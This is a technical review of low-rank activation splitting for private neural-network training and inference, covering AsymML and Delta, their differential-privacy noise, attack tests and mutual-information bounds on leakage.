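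A 1×1 convolution only mixes channels, so if every input channel is a blend of the same r pictures, every output channel is too. A 3×3 convolution also mixes neighbouring pixels, so it behaves like a 1×1 convolution on nine slightly shifted copies of each channel. The bound depends on how much these copies differ, and shifted copies of a smooth picture look much alike. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, Niu and colleagues found that the nine copies had an average entropy of about 1, equivalent to two channels, and that larger filters gave higher entropy. Batch normalisation rescales each channel and adds a constant, and the constant accounts for the one extra pattern.

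The proofs assume that the activation consists only of r principal channels. Real activations also have a residual, which can determine a filter's output. On the two-channel matrix, a filter that subtracts the second channel from the first cancels the common picture completely, so its output, (1, −1), comes entirely from the residual. Networks do learn filters that compare channels, and the output of those filters depends only on the supposedly unimportant residual.

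ReLU can also raise the rank. The channels (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are negatives of each other, so one principal channel describes both and μ is 0. ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which need two principal channels, and μ rises to its maximum of 1. Niu and colleagues considered a general bound for ReLU infeasible, so they compared the entropy before and after ReLU in random and trained networks and found a very small difference.

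The speed tests used a simple schedule based on these findings. The first convolutional layer keeps one principal channel, and each further convolution in VGG (or block of layers in ResNet) doubles the number, up to a cap of 32. Without the cap, the twelve doublings across VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers would give 4,096 channels, far more than the 512 in its widest layers. The proved bounds alone therefore give no useful limit for the deeper half of the network. The cap is based on the finding that 32 channels were enough in practice.

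### Why a weak residual still needs noise

Niu and Avestimehr originally split the data without adding noise. They kept at least 97% of each activation's energy in the enclave, or 80% in a faster setting, which they described as exposing around 20% of the information.

A residual with little energy can still carry a lot of information, though. If its amplitude is a twentieth of the original's, it looks faint on a screen, but whoever operates the GPU can multiply every entry by 20. If only one principal channel of a colour photograph stays in the enclave, the residual is mostly a picture of colour differences, and a person in a red coat on a grey street would still stand out in it. Without noise, the GPU receives the residual at the full precision of its number format.

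The 2021 preprint therefore estimated mutual information, the average number of bits that the residual reveals about the input. In the first convolutional layer, where the leak was greatest, the residual carried about 4% of the input's information on CIFAR-10 and 8% on ImageNet. Gaussian noise at a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.05 halved the leak and lowered accuracy by less than 0.5% in every network tested.

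These percentages are less reliable than their precision suggests. The denominator is the input's information about itself, which is infinite for continuous values, so the ratio depends on how the estimator handles a quantity it cannot measure. The percentages are also averages over a dataset, so a few pictures could leak far more than the rest.

### The privacy theorem

The published version replaced these estimates with differential privacy for the residual. Its proof considers two training sets that differ in one record, and a training step that draws any given record with probability q. Let Δ be the most by which exchanging that record can move the residual. For ε up to 1, the noise is

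σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25q/δ)) / ε

If the step does not draw the record, the GPU receives the same data whether or not the record is in the dataset. If the step does draw it, the proof follows the classical Gaussian mechanism with slack δ/q instead of δ, because the step draws the record with probability q. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the factor multiplying Δ falls from 4.84 to 3.40. This reduction does not apply to a single photograph sent for inference.

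Splitting the activation gives the larger reduction in noise. If the residual holds at most a fraction ξ of the activation's norm, the sensitivity Δ shrinks to ξ times its original value. The noise's standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, and its variance by ξ². Because sensitivity is a worst-case measure, the limit must hold for every record, but the enclave can enforce it by clipping larger residuals.

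Niu and colleagues compared the noise with and without the split at ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ξ = 0.05. On CIFAR-10, σ was 0.12 with the split and 2.5 without it; on ImageNet, it was 0.11 and 2.2. In both cases, the split reduced the standard deviation by a factor of about 20 and the variance by a factor of about 400. The ε applies only to the noisy residual, and the strength of the privacy guarantee over a whole training run is debatable.

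The 97% rule is not enough to justify ξ = 0.05. Energy is the square of the norm, so a residual with 3% of the energy has √0.03, or 17%, of the norm. Reducing that to 5% requires keeping 99.75% of the energy in the enclave. For some pictures, very few channels are enough. In the three-channel example from Niu's slides, keeping only the first leaves a residual with 5.4% of the norm. Other pictures, such as those with strong and varied colours, would need more channels or heavier clipping.

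The smaller σ improves the signal-to-noise ratio of the merged output by 26 dB, because the low-rank part keeps its full strength while the noise is 20 times weaker. The GPU receives the residual, which shrinks along with its noise, so its signal-to-noise ratio is no better than that of a whole activation under full noise.

In the earlier example of an array clipped to norm 1, noise with σ = 4.84 hid even a pattern that held all the energy. With ξ = 0.05, σ falls to 0.24, and the pattern is about four times as strong as the noise, so the later layers can detect it. The GPU's operator cannot use this advantage directly, because the pattern stays in the enclave.

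### Accuracy

To see how much each part contributes, Niu and colleagues compared four training schemes: no protection, the low-rank part alone, AsymML with both the low-rank part and the residual, and noise on the whole, unsplit activation. At the same privacy budget, AsymML lost much less accuracy than noise on the whole activation, as expected from the σ values.

Using the low-rank part alone already gave good accuracy, and AsymML improved on it by 1.45 percentage points with VGG-16 and 2.59 points with ResNet-18. In their conference slides, Niu and colleagues conclude that the network still needs the residual to match the original model's accuracy.

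Those 1.45 and 2.59 points of accuracy are the only benefit of exposing the residual. A network that discarded the residual would send no activations to the GPU and so would need no noise. Inference would not need the GPU at all, since the low-rank convolution already runs in the enclave. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the exposure depends on the application. A photo-sorting service might well want it, whereas a hospital might prefer to lose two points and keep everything in the enclave.

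### Speed

Niu and colleagues timed the system on ImageNet-sized images, using an Intel SGX processor and an Nvidia Quadro RTX 5000. The table shows its speedup over running everything in the enclave.

| Network | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.5× | 7.7× |
| VGG-19 | 7.6× | 11.2× |
| ResNet-18 | 5.8× | 5.8× |
| ResNet-34 | 5.8× | 7.2× |

AsymML was still about 15 times slower in training than an unprotected GPU. Based on the timings Niu and Avestimehr reported for VGG-16 on similar hardware, one pass through ImageNet's 1.3 million training images would take about 50 minutes on the GPU and almost four days in the enclave. A speed-up of 7.5 times would cut the four days to about half a day. For inference, AsymML was slightly slower than Slalom, which does no convolutions in the enclave.

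Moving data takes longer than computing in the early layers, where the activations are largest. The backward pass has a longer delay than the forward pass because it has to transfer gradients for both the weights and the activations. In earlier work by Niu and Avestimehr, lowering the energy in the enclave from 97% to 80% nearly halved the enclave's computation but shortened a VGG-16 training step only from 1.78 to 1.55 seconds. A smaller r therefore gives up privacy for very little speed. Niu and colleagues suggest that hardware on which the processor and GPU share memory could remove much of the delay.

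Niu's defence slides describe both the "heavy layer-wise communication" and the formal privacy guarantee as "still not good enough". *All Rivers Run to the Sea* (Niu, Ali and colleagues, 2023) reports that a training step of ResNet-18 on small images took 237 milliseconds with AsymML, 1,372 in the enclave alone, and 62 with Delta, a successor that does not exchange data at every layer.

### The authors' attack tests

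Niu and colleagues tested the defence with the Secret Revealer, a reconstruction attack from 2020. The attacker first uses public images to train a generator, which produces a picture from a residual, and a second network, which scores how real a picture looks. The attacker then searches for the picture that the target network assigns to the right class with the highest confidence.

The reconstructions had a PSNR of about 9.4 dB and an SSIM of about 0.1. That PSNR corresponds to a typical error of 86 brightness levels out of 255, and is worse than the roughly 12 dB that a plain grey square would score against an average CIFAR-10 picture.

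The Secret Revealer clearly failed, but partly because it searches for a realistic picture of the right class rather than the original picture. A convincing picture of a different horse would meet that goal and still score badly on PSNR. The tests did not include an attack like that of He and colleagues, which would search for a picture whose residual matches the one on the GPU.

They also gave the attacker's generator only a single residual, whereas the GPU's operator receives one at every convolutional layer and, in training, new ones each time the same picture is used. Niu and colleagues also report that AsymML protects against gradient attacks, which reconstruct training images from the changes to the weights. Neither kind of test covers an attacker who combines the residuals with the pattern of zeros that ReLU leaves in the gradients. The threat model excludes side-channel attacks on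 the enclave, which would matter more here than in most systems because the enclave holds the low-rank part of every picture without noise.

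## Adding a frequency split and one-bit residuals: Delta

AsymML sends data between the enclave and the GPU at every convolutional layer, which makes it slow and gives the GPU's operator many views of the same image. In Delta, Niu and colleagues split the activation only once, after the first convolutional layer. A small private model processes the main part in the enclave or on the user's own device, and a large public model processes the residual on the GPU. Each model scores every class, and the enclave adds the two sets of scores to reach a prediction, which it does not share with the GPU.

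The single split also avoids a leak in AsymML, where the GPU needed gradients whose zeros showed where each filter responded to the clean image. Delta's GPU applies ReLU only to values it has computed from the noisy residual, so the zeros add no information beyond what is already in the residual.

### Splitting across channels and across space

Delta first uses a singular value decomposition, as AsymML does, to pick out the strongest principal channels. It then splits each channel by spatial frequency using the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG also uses. The DCT writes a block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies describe edges and texture.

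A row of four pixels with values 10, 8, 2 and 4 can be split into two blocks of two. The flat pattern in each block is its average, which gives 9, 9, 3, 3 and leaves a remainder of 1, −1, −1, 1. The remainder holds only 4 of the row's 184 units of energy, or about 2%. The enclave needs to store only the 9 and the 3, a picture half as wide as the original. Delta does this in two dimensions with larger blocks.

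| Setting | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each channel after the first layer | 32×32 | 56×56 |
| Principal channels kept, out of 64 | 8 | 12 |
| DCT block | 16×16 | 14×14 |
| Low frequencies kept per block | 8×8 | 7×7 |
| Size of each private channel | 16×16 | 28×28 |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The private part of each image needs only eight 256-pixel pictures and 512 weights for combining them, about 4% as many numbers as the first layer's 65,536 outputs.

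The residual contains the principal channels that the enclave did not keep and the high frequencies of those it did. It has as many entries as the original activation. Niu and colleagues chose the number of principal channels to keep more than 95% of the information private, but the DCT then moves the fine detail of those channels into the residual. This detail includes edges, which hold little energy but are enough for people to recognise objects in line drawings. The frequency split therefore reduces the private model's computation but gives up some privacy. Niu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and note that keeping more channels or frequencies would leak less but require more private computation.

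### The private model

The private model is a smaller version of the original network. Each layer of the original applies n filters of size 3×3 to its input. The private model applies only q of these filters, where q is less than n, and then mixes the results with n filters of size 1×1. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and q = 16, this takes 10,240 multiplications per pixel instead of 36,864. The private model's inputs also have a quarter as many pixels, so the layer needs about 7% of the original multiplications.

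Niu and colleagues prove that such a pair of layers can reproduce the original layer's output exactly if that output has rank q. However, their proof builds the small filters from the principal channels of one input. Principal channels differ between images, but a network has to use the same filters for every image. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that one small model will work for a whole dataset, and the evidence that the private model works is its measured accuracy.

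### One bit per entry

The residual goes through three steps before it leaves the enclave.

1. The enclave clips it to a norm of at most C.
2. It adds independent Gaussian noise to every entry.
3. It sends 1 for each entry that is zero or positive and 0 for each entry that is negative.

The sensitivity is C because Niu and colleagues compare the case where a record is present with the case where it is absent. Taking the sign uses only the noisy values, so it cannot weaken the differential privacy guarantee.

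Sending one bit per entry instead of 32 reduces the traffic by a factor of 32. A CIFAR-10 residual shrinks from about 262 kilobytes to 8, which is still more than the 3 kilobytes of the image itself.

The noise has to be added before the sign is taken, because the sign discards size. Without noise, the signs would expose the pattern of a very faint residual to the GPU as clearly as that of a strong one. With noise, each bit is random but biased towards the entry's true sign. For an entry of 0.5, the bit is 1 with probability 69% if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is 5, the probability is 54%, and the bit reveals very little on its own.

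In Niu and colleagues' tests with ε = 1.4, rounding to one bit lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

### Separate gradients

Training could leak the private model's scores, z_main, even if the residual were perfectly safe. Ordinary training would send both models the gradient softmax(z_main + z_res) − y. Here z_res is the public model's scores, and y is the correct label, written as a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. The GPU's operator knows z_res and could work backwards from the gradient to z_main, apart from a constant added to every class's score.

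Delta therefore uses two different gradients:

private model: softmax(z_main + z_res) − y

public model: softmax(z_res) − y

Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. The private scores are (2, 0) and the public scores are (0, 0). The ordinary gradient would be (−0.12, 0.12), from which the operator could calculate that the private scores differ by 2. Delta instead sends the public model (−0.5, 0.5), which doesn't depend on the private scores.

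The drawback is that the public model learns to classify images by itself. With the ordinary gradient, it would barely change for images that the private model already classified correctly and would learn mostly from the rest, where the combined system needs improvement.

The separate gradient reveals the label of every training image to the operator, because its only negative entry is the one for the correct class. The privacy theorem does not cover this leak. It treats all work on the GPU as further processing of the noisy residuals, but the gradient also depends on the label y.

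### Making each noisy residual once

Training normally uses each image many times. If the enclave drew new noise each time, the operator could reduce the noise by averaging the copies of a residual, and averaging 100 copies would cut the noise's standard deviation to a tenth. Averaging would also work on one-bit copies, because the share of 1s at each position would gradually reveal the value there.

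Delta avoids this by training in two stages. In the first, the enclave trains the first layer and the private model without the residual, so the GPU receives nothing. The enclave then freezes the first layer, computes the residual of every training image, adds noise once and stores the resulting bits. In the second, the private model continues to train while the public model trains on the stored bits. The operator learns nothing more from seeing the same bits again.

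The stored bits take up about 410 megabytes for CIFAR-10 and 32 gigabytes for ImageNet. A more important drawback is that the first layer cannot adapt to the public model, since any change to that layer would change the residuals. Caching also conflicts with the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping images in every pass, because each new version of an image would need its own noisy residual. At inference, a user who submitted the same photograph repeatedly would need a similar cache.

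### Accuracy

Niu and colleagues compared Delta with a version of the original network that clips the whole activation and adds noise to it. Both used ResNet-18 with a stated budget of ε = 1.4 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Dataset | Noise on the residual (Delta) | Noise on the whole activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 69.6% | 22.8 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.4% | 48.3% | 23.1 points |
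| ImageNet | 65.9% | 34.4% | 31.5 points |

The Delta paper shows the accuracy of the unprotected networks only in a bar chart and describes Delta without noise as comparable. Without noise and with full-precision residuals, Delta scored 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and 75.1% on CIFAR-100. Compared with these scores, noise and rounding together lower Delta's accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 on CIFAR-100, whereas adding noise to the whole activation lowers accuracy by more than 24 points on either dataset.

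Nearly all of Delta's advantage comes from the private model, which receives its input without any noise, rather than from the residual noise.

### What the noisy residual adds

The supplement to the published paper makes it possible to separate the contributions of the two models. The figures are again for ResNet-18.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Private model alone | 92.0% | 69.8% |
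| With the noisy one-bit residual, ε = 1.4 | 92.4% | 71.4% |
| With a one-bit residual, no noise | 93.7% | 74.8% |
| With a full-precision residual, no noise | 94.0% | 75.1% |

The noisy residual adds 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, barely more than the ±0.3 margin that Niu and colleagues give for the combined score, and 1.6 points on CIFAR-100, where the margin is ±0.1. The private model alone therefore accounts for most of Delta's lead over noise on the whole activation: 22.4 of 22.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.5 of 23.1 on CIFAR-100.

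Without noise, the residual adds 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100, but adding noise removes about three quarters of the first gain and two thirds of the second. Looser privacy budgets, such as the 9 and 17 that Niu and colleagues also tested, should recover some of this loss, but they weaken the protection.

When Niu and colleagues tested stricter privacy budgets, as low as ε = 0.05, they found that the combined system could be less accurate than the private model alone, because the public model's scores were mostly noise and interfered with the private model's. For users who need such strict privacy, they recommend training only the private model.

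Niu and colleagues plot the private model's ImageNet accuracy on a scale marked from 64% to 70%. Delta scored 65.9% at ε = 1.4, so the noisy residual probably adds at most about two points there.

The usual reason for exposing data to a GPU is speed. Niu and colleagues timed ResNet-18 on batches of 32 CIFAR-100 images.

| System | Training step | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Original network in the enclave | 1,372 ms | 510 ms |
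| AsymML | 237 ms | 95 ms |
| Slalom | not supported | 84 ms |
| Delta | 62 ms | 20 ms |

Delta is 22 times faster than the enclave in training and 25 times faster in inference. It would be at least as fast without the public model, because the two models run in parallel and Niu and colleagues report that the private one takes longer. This is despite the private model needing only 48 million multiplications per image, compared with 547 million for the public model.

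The GPU thus does more than 90% of the arithmetic and adds 0.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. Niu and colleagues argue in their slides that the lightweight model achieves good accuracy "but still residuals are useful". That is fair for CIFAR-100, but exposing the residuals is hard to justify for the gain on CIFAR-10. A better test would compare Delta with a somewhat larger private model, which might gain a point or two without exposing anything.

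### How much noise the experiments used

The whole-activation results also raise doubts about the stated budget. At ε = 1.4, predictions made only from a noisy activation can be at most 31% accurate with ten classes and 0.4% with a thousand, but the network scored 69.6% on CIFAR-10 and 34.4% on ImageNet. The stated budget therefore cannot apply to replacing one photograph with another. This is partly because the budget was reduced to account for random sampling of training images, which is debatable when the GPU receives every image's residual.

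The noise level is unclear as well. Niu and colleagues' slides from February 2024 list the same accuracies under ε = 1 and give the noise, for batches of b images from a dataset of N, as

σ = (b/N) · (C/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

The published version changes the budget to 1.4 and the formula to

σ = C · √(2 ln(2/δ′)/ε′)

where ε′ and δ′ are the budget before the reduction for sampling. With the CIFAR-10 settings, which are batches of 64 from 50,000 images and δ = 10⁻⁶, the older formula gives σ = 0.007C and the newer one gives σ = 1.4C. The noise differs by a factor of about 200, yet the accuracies are identical, so at most one of the formulas can describe the noise in the experiments.

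The results fit the larger value poorly. By the earlier ceiling argument, no classifier could exceed about 45% accuracy on ten classes under Gaussian noise with σ = 1.4C. If the test images were clipped and noised in the same way as the training images, the noise must have been smaller than that for accuracy to reach 69.6%.

This matters for the residual because a typical entry is at most C/256. With σ = 0.007C, about 72% of the bits for entries of that size would have the correct sign, enough to reveal a rough version of the residual. With σ = 1.4C, the share would be 50.1%, barely above chance.

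### The authors' attack tests

Niu and colleagues again used the Secret Revealer, this time against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They gave its generator the one-bit residuals as a starting point. They measured SSIM and how often the target network classified a reconstruction correctly, which would happen 1% of the time by chance.

| What the attacker receives | SSIM | Correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Residual without noise | 0.18 | 6.75% |
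| Residual with noise, ε = 1.4 | 0.09 | 2.13% |
| No residual | 0.08 | 1% |

Some reconstructions made without noise showed the outlines of objects, as expected from a residual that contains the image's high frequencies. When noise was added, the attacker did little better than one with no residual, although 2.13% is still twice the rate of guessing.

The noise clearly weakened the Secret Revealer attack, but this attack is poorly suited to recovering the original picture. Even a noise-free residual gave an SSIM of only 0.18. An attacker with similar photographs could run them through the first layer, make noisy residuals from them and train a network to reconstruct each photograph from its residual. Niu and colleagues did not report such a test.

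They also tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular image was in the training set. The attack, ML-Leaks, looks for differences in the public model's confidence between training images and other images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. An attacker who already had 5,000 of the training images was right 56% of the time without noise and 52% with it. With 10,000 images, the figures were 60% and 55%.

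Niu and colleagues point out that real attackers may have no training images, which would make the attack harder. But the average can be close to 50% even if an attacker confidently identifies a few unusual images. Niu and colleagues also left out attacks that need the system's predicted labels, which Delta keeps private, and others they considered susceptible to noise.

### Low-rank structure in text

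Delta has so far been a method for images, but Niu and colleagues list language models as future work. In one demonstration, they turned an 80-word passage into word embeddings with Word2Vec, an early embedding model, and kept only 16 of the 80 principal vectors. Converting the result back into words gave almost the same passage, with "is" changed to "are" in one place. Niu later reported that the internal activations of language models also have low-rank structure, which is stronger for longer inputs.

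This suggests that a small private model could receive most of a text's content, but does not establish that the residual would be safe to expose. To read a text, an attacker only has to choose each word from a known vocabulary, which can take much less detail than reconstructing a photograph.

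## Counting the bits that pass through the noise when data are low-rank

Several research groups treat mutual information as the proper measure of leakage, and Niu and colleagues estimated it for AsymML's residual. Mutual information averages over the inputs people actually send, whereas differential privacy covers the worst case over all pairs of inputs.

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the attacker's uncertainty about the input X before seeing Y, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. One bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2020) chose mutual information in *Shredder* because they thought the danger in outsourced inference was the amount of raw information sent out.

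A limit on the mutual information between X and Y applies to every attack, because a reconstruction computed from Y cannot contain more information about X than Y does. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) relies on this to protect language models in split inference.

### The bound for Gaussian noise

Let X be an array of d values and Z independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every entry. Differential entropy, written h, measures the uncertainty of a continuous quantity. For someone who knows X, the only uncertainty left in X + Z is the noise, so

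I(X; X+Z) = h(X+Z) − h(Z)

The entropy of the noise is (d/2)·log₂(2πeσ²). The other term depends on the full distribution of the data, which nobody knows, but the covariance sets a limit on it. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of the data along their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the data are uncorrelated between them. The noise adds σ² to each variance. Of all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, a standard result that Liu and colleagues also use. Therefore

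h(X+Z) ≤ ½ Σ log₂(2πe(λᵢ + σ²))

and subtracting the entropy of the noise gives

I(X; X+Z) ≤ ½ Σ log₂(1 + λᵢ/σ²)

Gaussian data reach this bound, because the sum of Gaussian data and Gaussian noise is Gaussian. Other data with the same covariance leak less. A direction with zero variance adds ½·log₂(1) = 0 bits, because the attacker sees only noise there.

Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, proved a more general form of the bound in which the data first pass through any deterministic function. The bound therefore applies to a noisy activation, with λᵢ as the activation's variances. *DarKnight* (2020) uses a related bound for much stronger noise that the trusted side later removes.

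The variances λᵢ describe how images differ across a dataset, so "low rank" has a different meaning here than in AsymML, whose SVD-channel entropy counts the patterns shared by the channels of a single image.

### Fewer bits, but a clearer picture

Suppose each data point has 3,072 values, like a CIFAR-10 image, with a total variance of 3,072, and the noise has σ = 1. The total signal-to-noise ratio is then 1, no matter how the variance is distributed. The table compares Gaussian data spread evenly over all directions with Gaussian data confined to 30 of them.

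| | Spread evenly | Confined to 30 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in each direction used | 1 | 102.4 |
| Bits per direction used | 0.5 | 3.35 |
| Total bits | 1,536 | 100 |
| Relative error of the best linear estimate | 50% | 1% |

The best linear estimate multiplies the observed value in each direction by λᵢ/(λᵢ + σ²), which leaves an average squared error of λᵢσ²/(λᵢ + σ²). With evenly spread data, the attacker halves every value, which leaves an average squared error of 0.5 per direction. With low-rank data, the attacker discards everything outside the 30 directions that contain the data, which reduces the total noise energy from about 3,072 to about 30.

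The attacker has to know the 30 directions to do this. An attacker who knew only the total variance would halve every value and get a 50% error in both cases. But a collection of similar photographs is enough to estimate the main directions, and the operator of a server that regularly processes such photographs probably has one.

Low rank therefore lowers the number of bits that pass through the noise while making the noise easier to remove. The number falls because there is less to learn about low-rank data. For Gaussian data with equal variance in each direction used, the relative mean squared error is 2^(−2b), where b is the number of bits per direction, so 100 bits spread over 30 directions leave an error of only about 1%. The total number of bits is hard to interpret without knowing the number of directions.

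Hoefler and colleagues found a similar gap in real activations. They sent only the positions, not the values, of the largest 5% of entries in a ResNet-18 activation. This takes about 0.29 bits per entry, compared with 16 for the full activation, which is more than a 50-fold reduction. Yet the SSIM of reconstructed pictures from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, fell by less than a quarter, from 0.559 with the full activation to 0.428.

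### Shaping the noise to the data

Noise in directions that the data never use protects nothing, so a defender can leave it out. Suppose the noise has variance eᵢ along principal direction i. Because ln(1 + t) is never more than t, the leak is at most ½ Σ λᵢ/eᵢ nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. Minimising the total noise power under a limit of β nats on this sum gives

eᵢ = √λᵢ · (Σ √λⱼ) / (2β)

The noise variance grows with the square root of the data's variance. If the data have variances of 81 and 1 in two directions, the shaped noise has variances in the ratio 9 to 1. The signal-to-noise ratios then also differ by a factor of 9, compared with 81 for equal noise.

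In the 30-direction example, a limit of half a nat requires noise with variance 3,072 in each of the 30 directions, and the best linear estimate then has a 97% error. Noise of the same strength in all 3,072 directions would have about 100 times as much total power. Xiao and Devadas conclude that the typical size of the noise grows with √p for data of rank p, whereas differential privacy requires it to grow with √d.

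How much this improves accuracy depends on the server. An unmodified network processes all the noise it receives, so its accuracy should improve when the noise is reduced. If the server already filters out the unused directions, accuracy would not improve, because the noise in those directions never reached the classifier.

Shaped noise also depends on an accurate estimate of the covariance. An unusual photograph may vary in a direction in which the defender's sample barely varied, and would have little protection there. If some direction gets no noise, the differential privacy guarantee fails completely. The algorithm of Xiao and Devadas, as *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) restates it, adds a small constant to every estimated variance, so every direction gets some noise. *On Local Mutual-Information Privacy* (2024) proves that if the defender knows only a limit on the data's average power,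 independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction gives the strongest guarantee for a given noise power.

### Withholding the strongest directions

The bound also quantifies the benefit of keeping the strongest directions on the trusted side, as AsymML does with principal channels. With variances of 81 and 1 and σ = 1, exposing both directions leaks 3.7 bits. Withholding the stronger one reduces the leak to 0.5 bits, and the attacker's best estimate of the weaker direction has a mean squared error of half that direction's variance.

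The defender gets that benefit only if the noise stays at its original level. If the defender scales the noise down with the residual, as AsymML does, the noise variance here falls to 1/81. The weak direction then leaks 3.2 bits, and the attacker recovers it to within about 1%.

Withholding the strong directions also protects them less in photographs than in Gaussian data. In Gaussian data, uncorrelated directions are independent, so the weak directions carry no information about the strong ones. In a photograph, faint edges show where the broad areas of light and dark begin and end, even if the edges and the broad areas are uncorrelated.

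### Estimating the bits in a real network

Even the Gaussian bound is hard to calculate for a large activation. The covariance matrix has 4.7 million distinct entries for 3,072 values and 2.1 billion for an activation with 65,536 values. Xiao and Devadas estimate the covariance from simulated outputs and set the noise to keep the leak below a target with a chosen confidence. The number of simulations needed for a given precision grows at least in proportion to the number of values.

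The result is still an upper bound and can be far too high. If the input is equally likely to be any of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the mutual information cannot exceed log₂(50,000), or 15.6 bits, even without noise. The Gaussian bound for the same images could be thousands of bits, because it treats them as samples from a continuous distribution.

Many researchers therefore train a neural network to estimate mutual information. The best-known method, MINE, trains a critic T that gives each pair of an input and an exposed value a score. Training maximises

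E_matched[T] − ln E_mismatched[e^T]

where matched pairs belong together and mismatched pairs combine an input with the exposed value of another. This expression can never exceed the true mutual information, except through sampling error. If training fails, the estimate is therefore too low, and a weak critic makes a leaky defence look private. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, give an extreme example, in which the exposed value is an exact copy of an input with 256 equally likely values. The leak is 8 bits, but a critic that scores every pair as zero gives an estimate of zero.

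Other methods estimate an upper bound. CLUB, which *InfoDecom* (2025) uses, takes the average log-probability of the exposed value given its own input and subtracts the average given an unrelated input. For equal Gaussian noise, the result is the total variance divided by σ², in nats. In the earlier example that is 4,432 bits for both kinds of data, although the true figures are 1,536 and 100, so the CLUB estimate does not reflect rank. A second network often has to learn the probabilities, and if it learns them badly, the result may not be an upper bound. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) notes that such estimates also need large amounts of data and computation.

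Shredder learns noise for an already trained network by balancing accuracy against leakage. Calculating mutual information at every training step would take too long, so Mireshghallah and colleagues used the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio instead. This measure is also the same for both kinds of data in the example. Across six networks, they estimated that the noise removed 74.70% of the mutual information and lowered accuracy by 1.58%.

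That percentage has the same weakness as AsymML's percentages, because the amount of information leaked without noise can be infinite. The noise is also less random than it appears, because the device draws fresh values each time but arranges them in one of 20 saved orders. The result is always close to one of 20 fixed patterns, and an attacker who obtained the patterns could try subtracting each in turn.

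Liu and colleagues choose where to cut a network in a way that avoids the estimation problem. They measure how far the activations of each class spread around their average, which is much easier to compute, and cut where each class has begun to form a tight cluster. In four image classifiers, reconstructions from such a cut had more than four times the squared error of those from an early layer.

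### From a privacy budget to a number of bits

A differential privacy guarantee also limits mutual information. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially-Private Deep Learning With Directional Noise*, proved that if a procedure is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, its output reveals at most

ε(e^ε − 1)/2 nats

about its input. They studied noise on training gradients, but the proof would also cover an activation. At ε = 1 the limit is 0.86 nats, or 1.2 bits. At ε = 5 it is 369 nats, which is much higher than necessary. Mutual information is an average of log-probability ratios, none of which can exceed ε, so ε nats is always a valid limit and is the lower of the two once ε passes 1.1.

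Gaussian noise never achieves δ = 0, so neither limit applies to it directly, but its leakage can be bounded by a separate calculation. If no two activations are more than Δ apart, a noisy activation reveals at most Δ²/(2σ²) nats about its input. With Δ = 1, the classical noise level for ε = 1 (σ = 4.84) allows 0.03 bits per input, and the exact level for ε = 10 (σ = 0.50) allows 2.9. Both are below the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten equally common classes, so accuracy suffers.

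Xiang and colleagues also tried to put more noise on the parameters that matter least to the model. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they reported 92.47% accuracy at ε = 5, compared with under 40% for the standard method and 93.01% without noise. This result is weak evidence for directional noise because the version that achieved it gives every parameter the same importance, so its noise is equal in all directions. The calculation also divides the privacy budget by the fraction of the data in each batch, so ε = 5 becomes about 1,430 before sampling. Random sampling reduces ε in proportion to that fraction only when ε is small, so the true guarantee is probably far weaker than stated.

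### Training for uncertainty about the input

A classifier needs few bits, at most 3.3 per image for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, so in principle an activation could be both useful and private. Noise that is equally strong in every direction does not separate the useful bits from the rest. *Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection* (2024) rejects noise for this reason, while InfoDecom removes redundant detail before adding noise.

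Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, train the device's layers to discard such detail. Their method starts from the conditional entropy H(x|z), the uncertainty about the input x that remains after seeing the noisy activation z. They proved that no attacker's mean squared error per pixel can be lower, on average, than

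(1/2πe) · e^(2H(x|z)/d)

where d is the number of input values and H is in nats. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) gives a similar result, in which the minimum error falls exponentially as mutual information rises.

The conditional entropy H(x|z) equals the entropy of the input minus the mutual information, so reducing this leak raises the minimum error. To estimate the leak, Xia and colleagues model the activations as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, three per class, and apply the Gaussian bound within each cluster. The distances between clusters help the classifier tell classes apart, while the spread within a cluster mostly reflects details of individual images, so training shrinks that spread relative to the noise. The same procedure can be added to other defences.

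They tested it on seven defences for CIFAR-10, with the first two convolutional layers of a VGG11 network on the device. The attacker knew those layers and had the full training set. The table gives results on test images.

| Defence | Accuracy | Attacker's MSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.86% | 0.0014 |
| Average of the seven defences | 88.91% | 0.0179 |
| The same, with entropy training | 88.92% | 0.0200 |
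| Strongest combination | 87.62% | 0.0355 |

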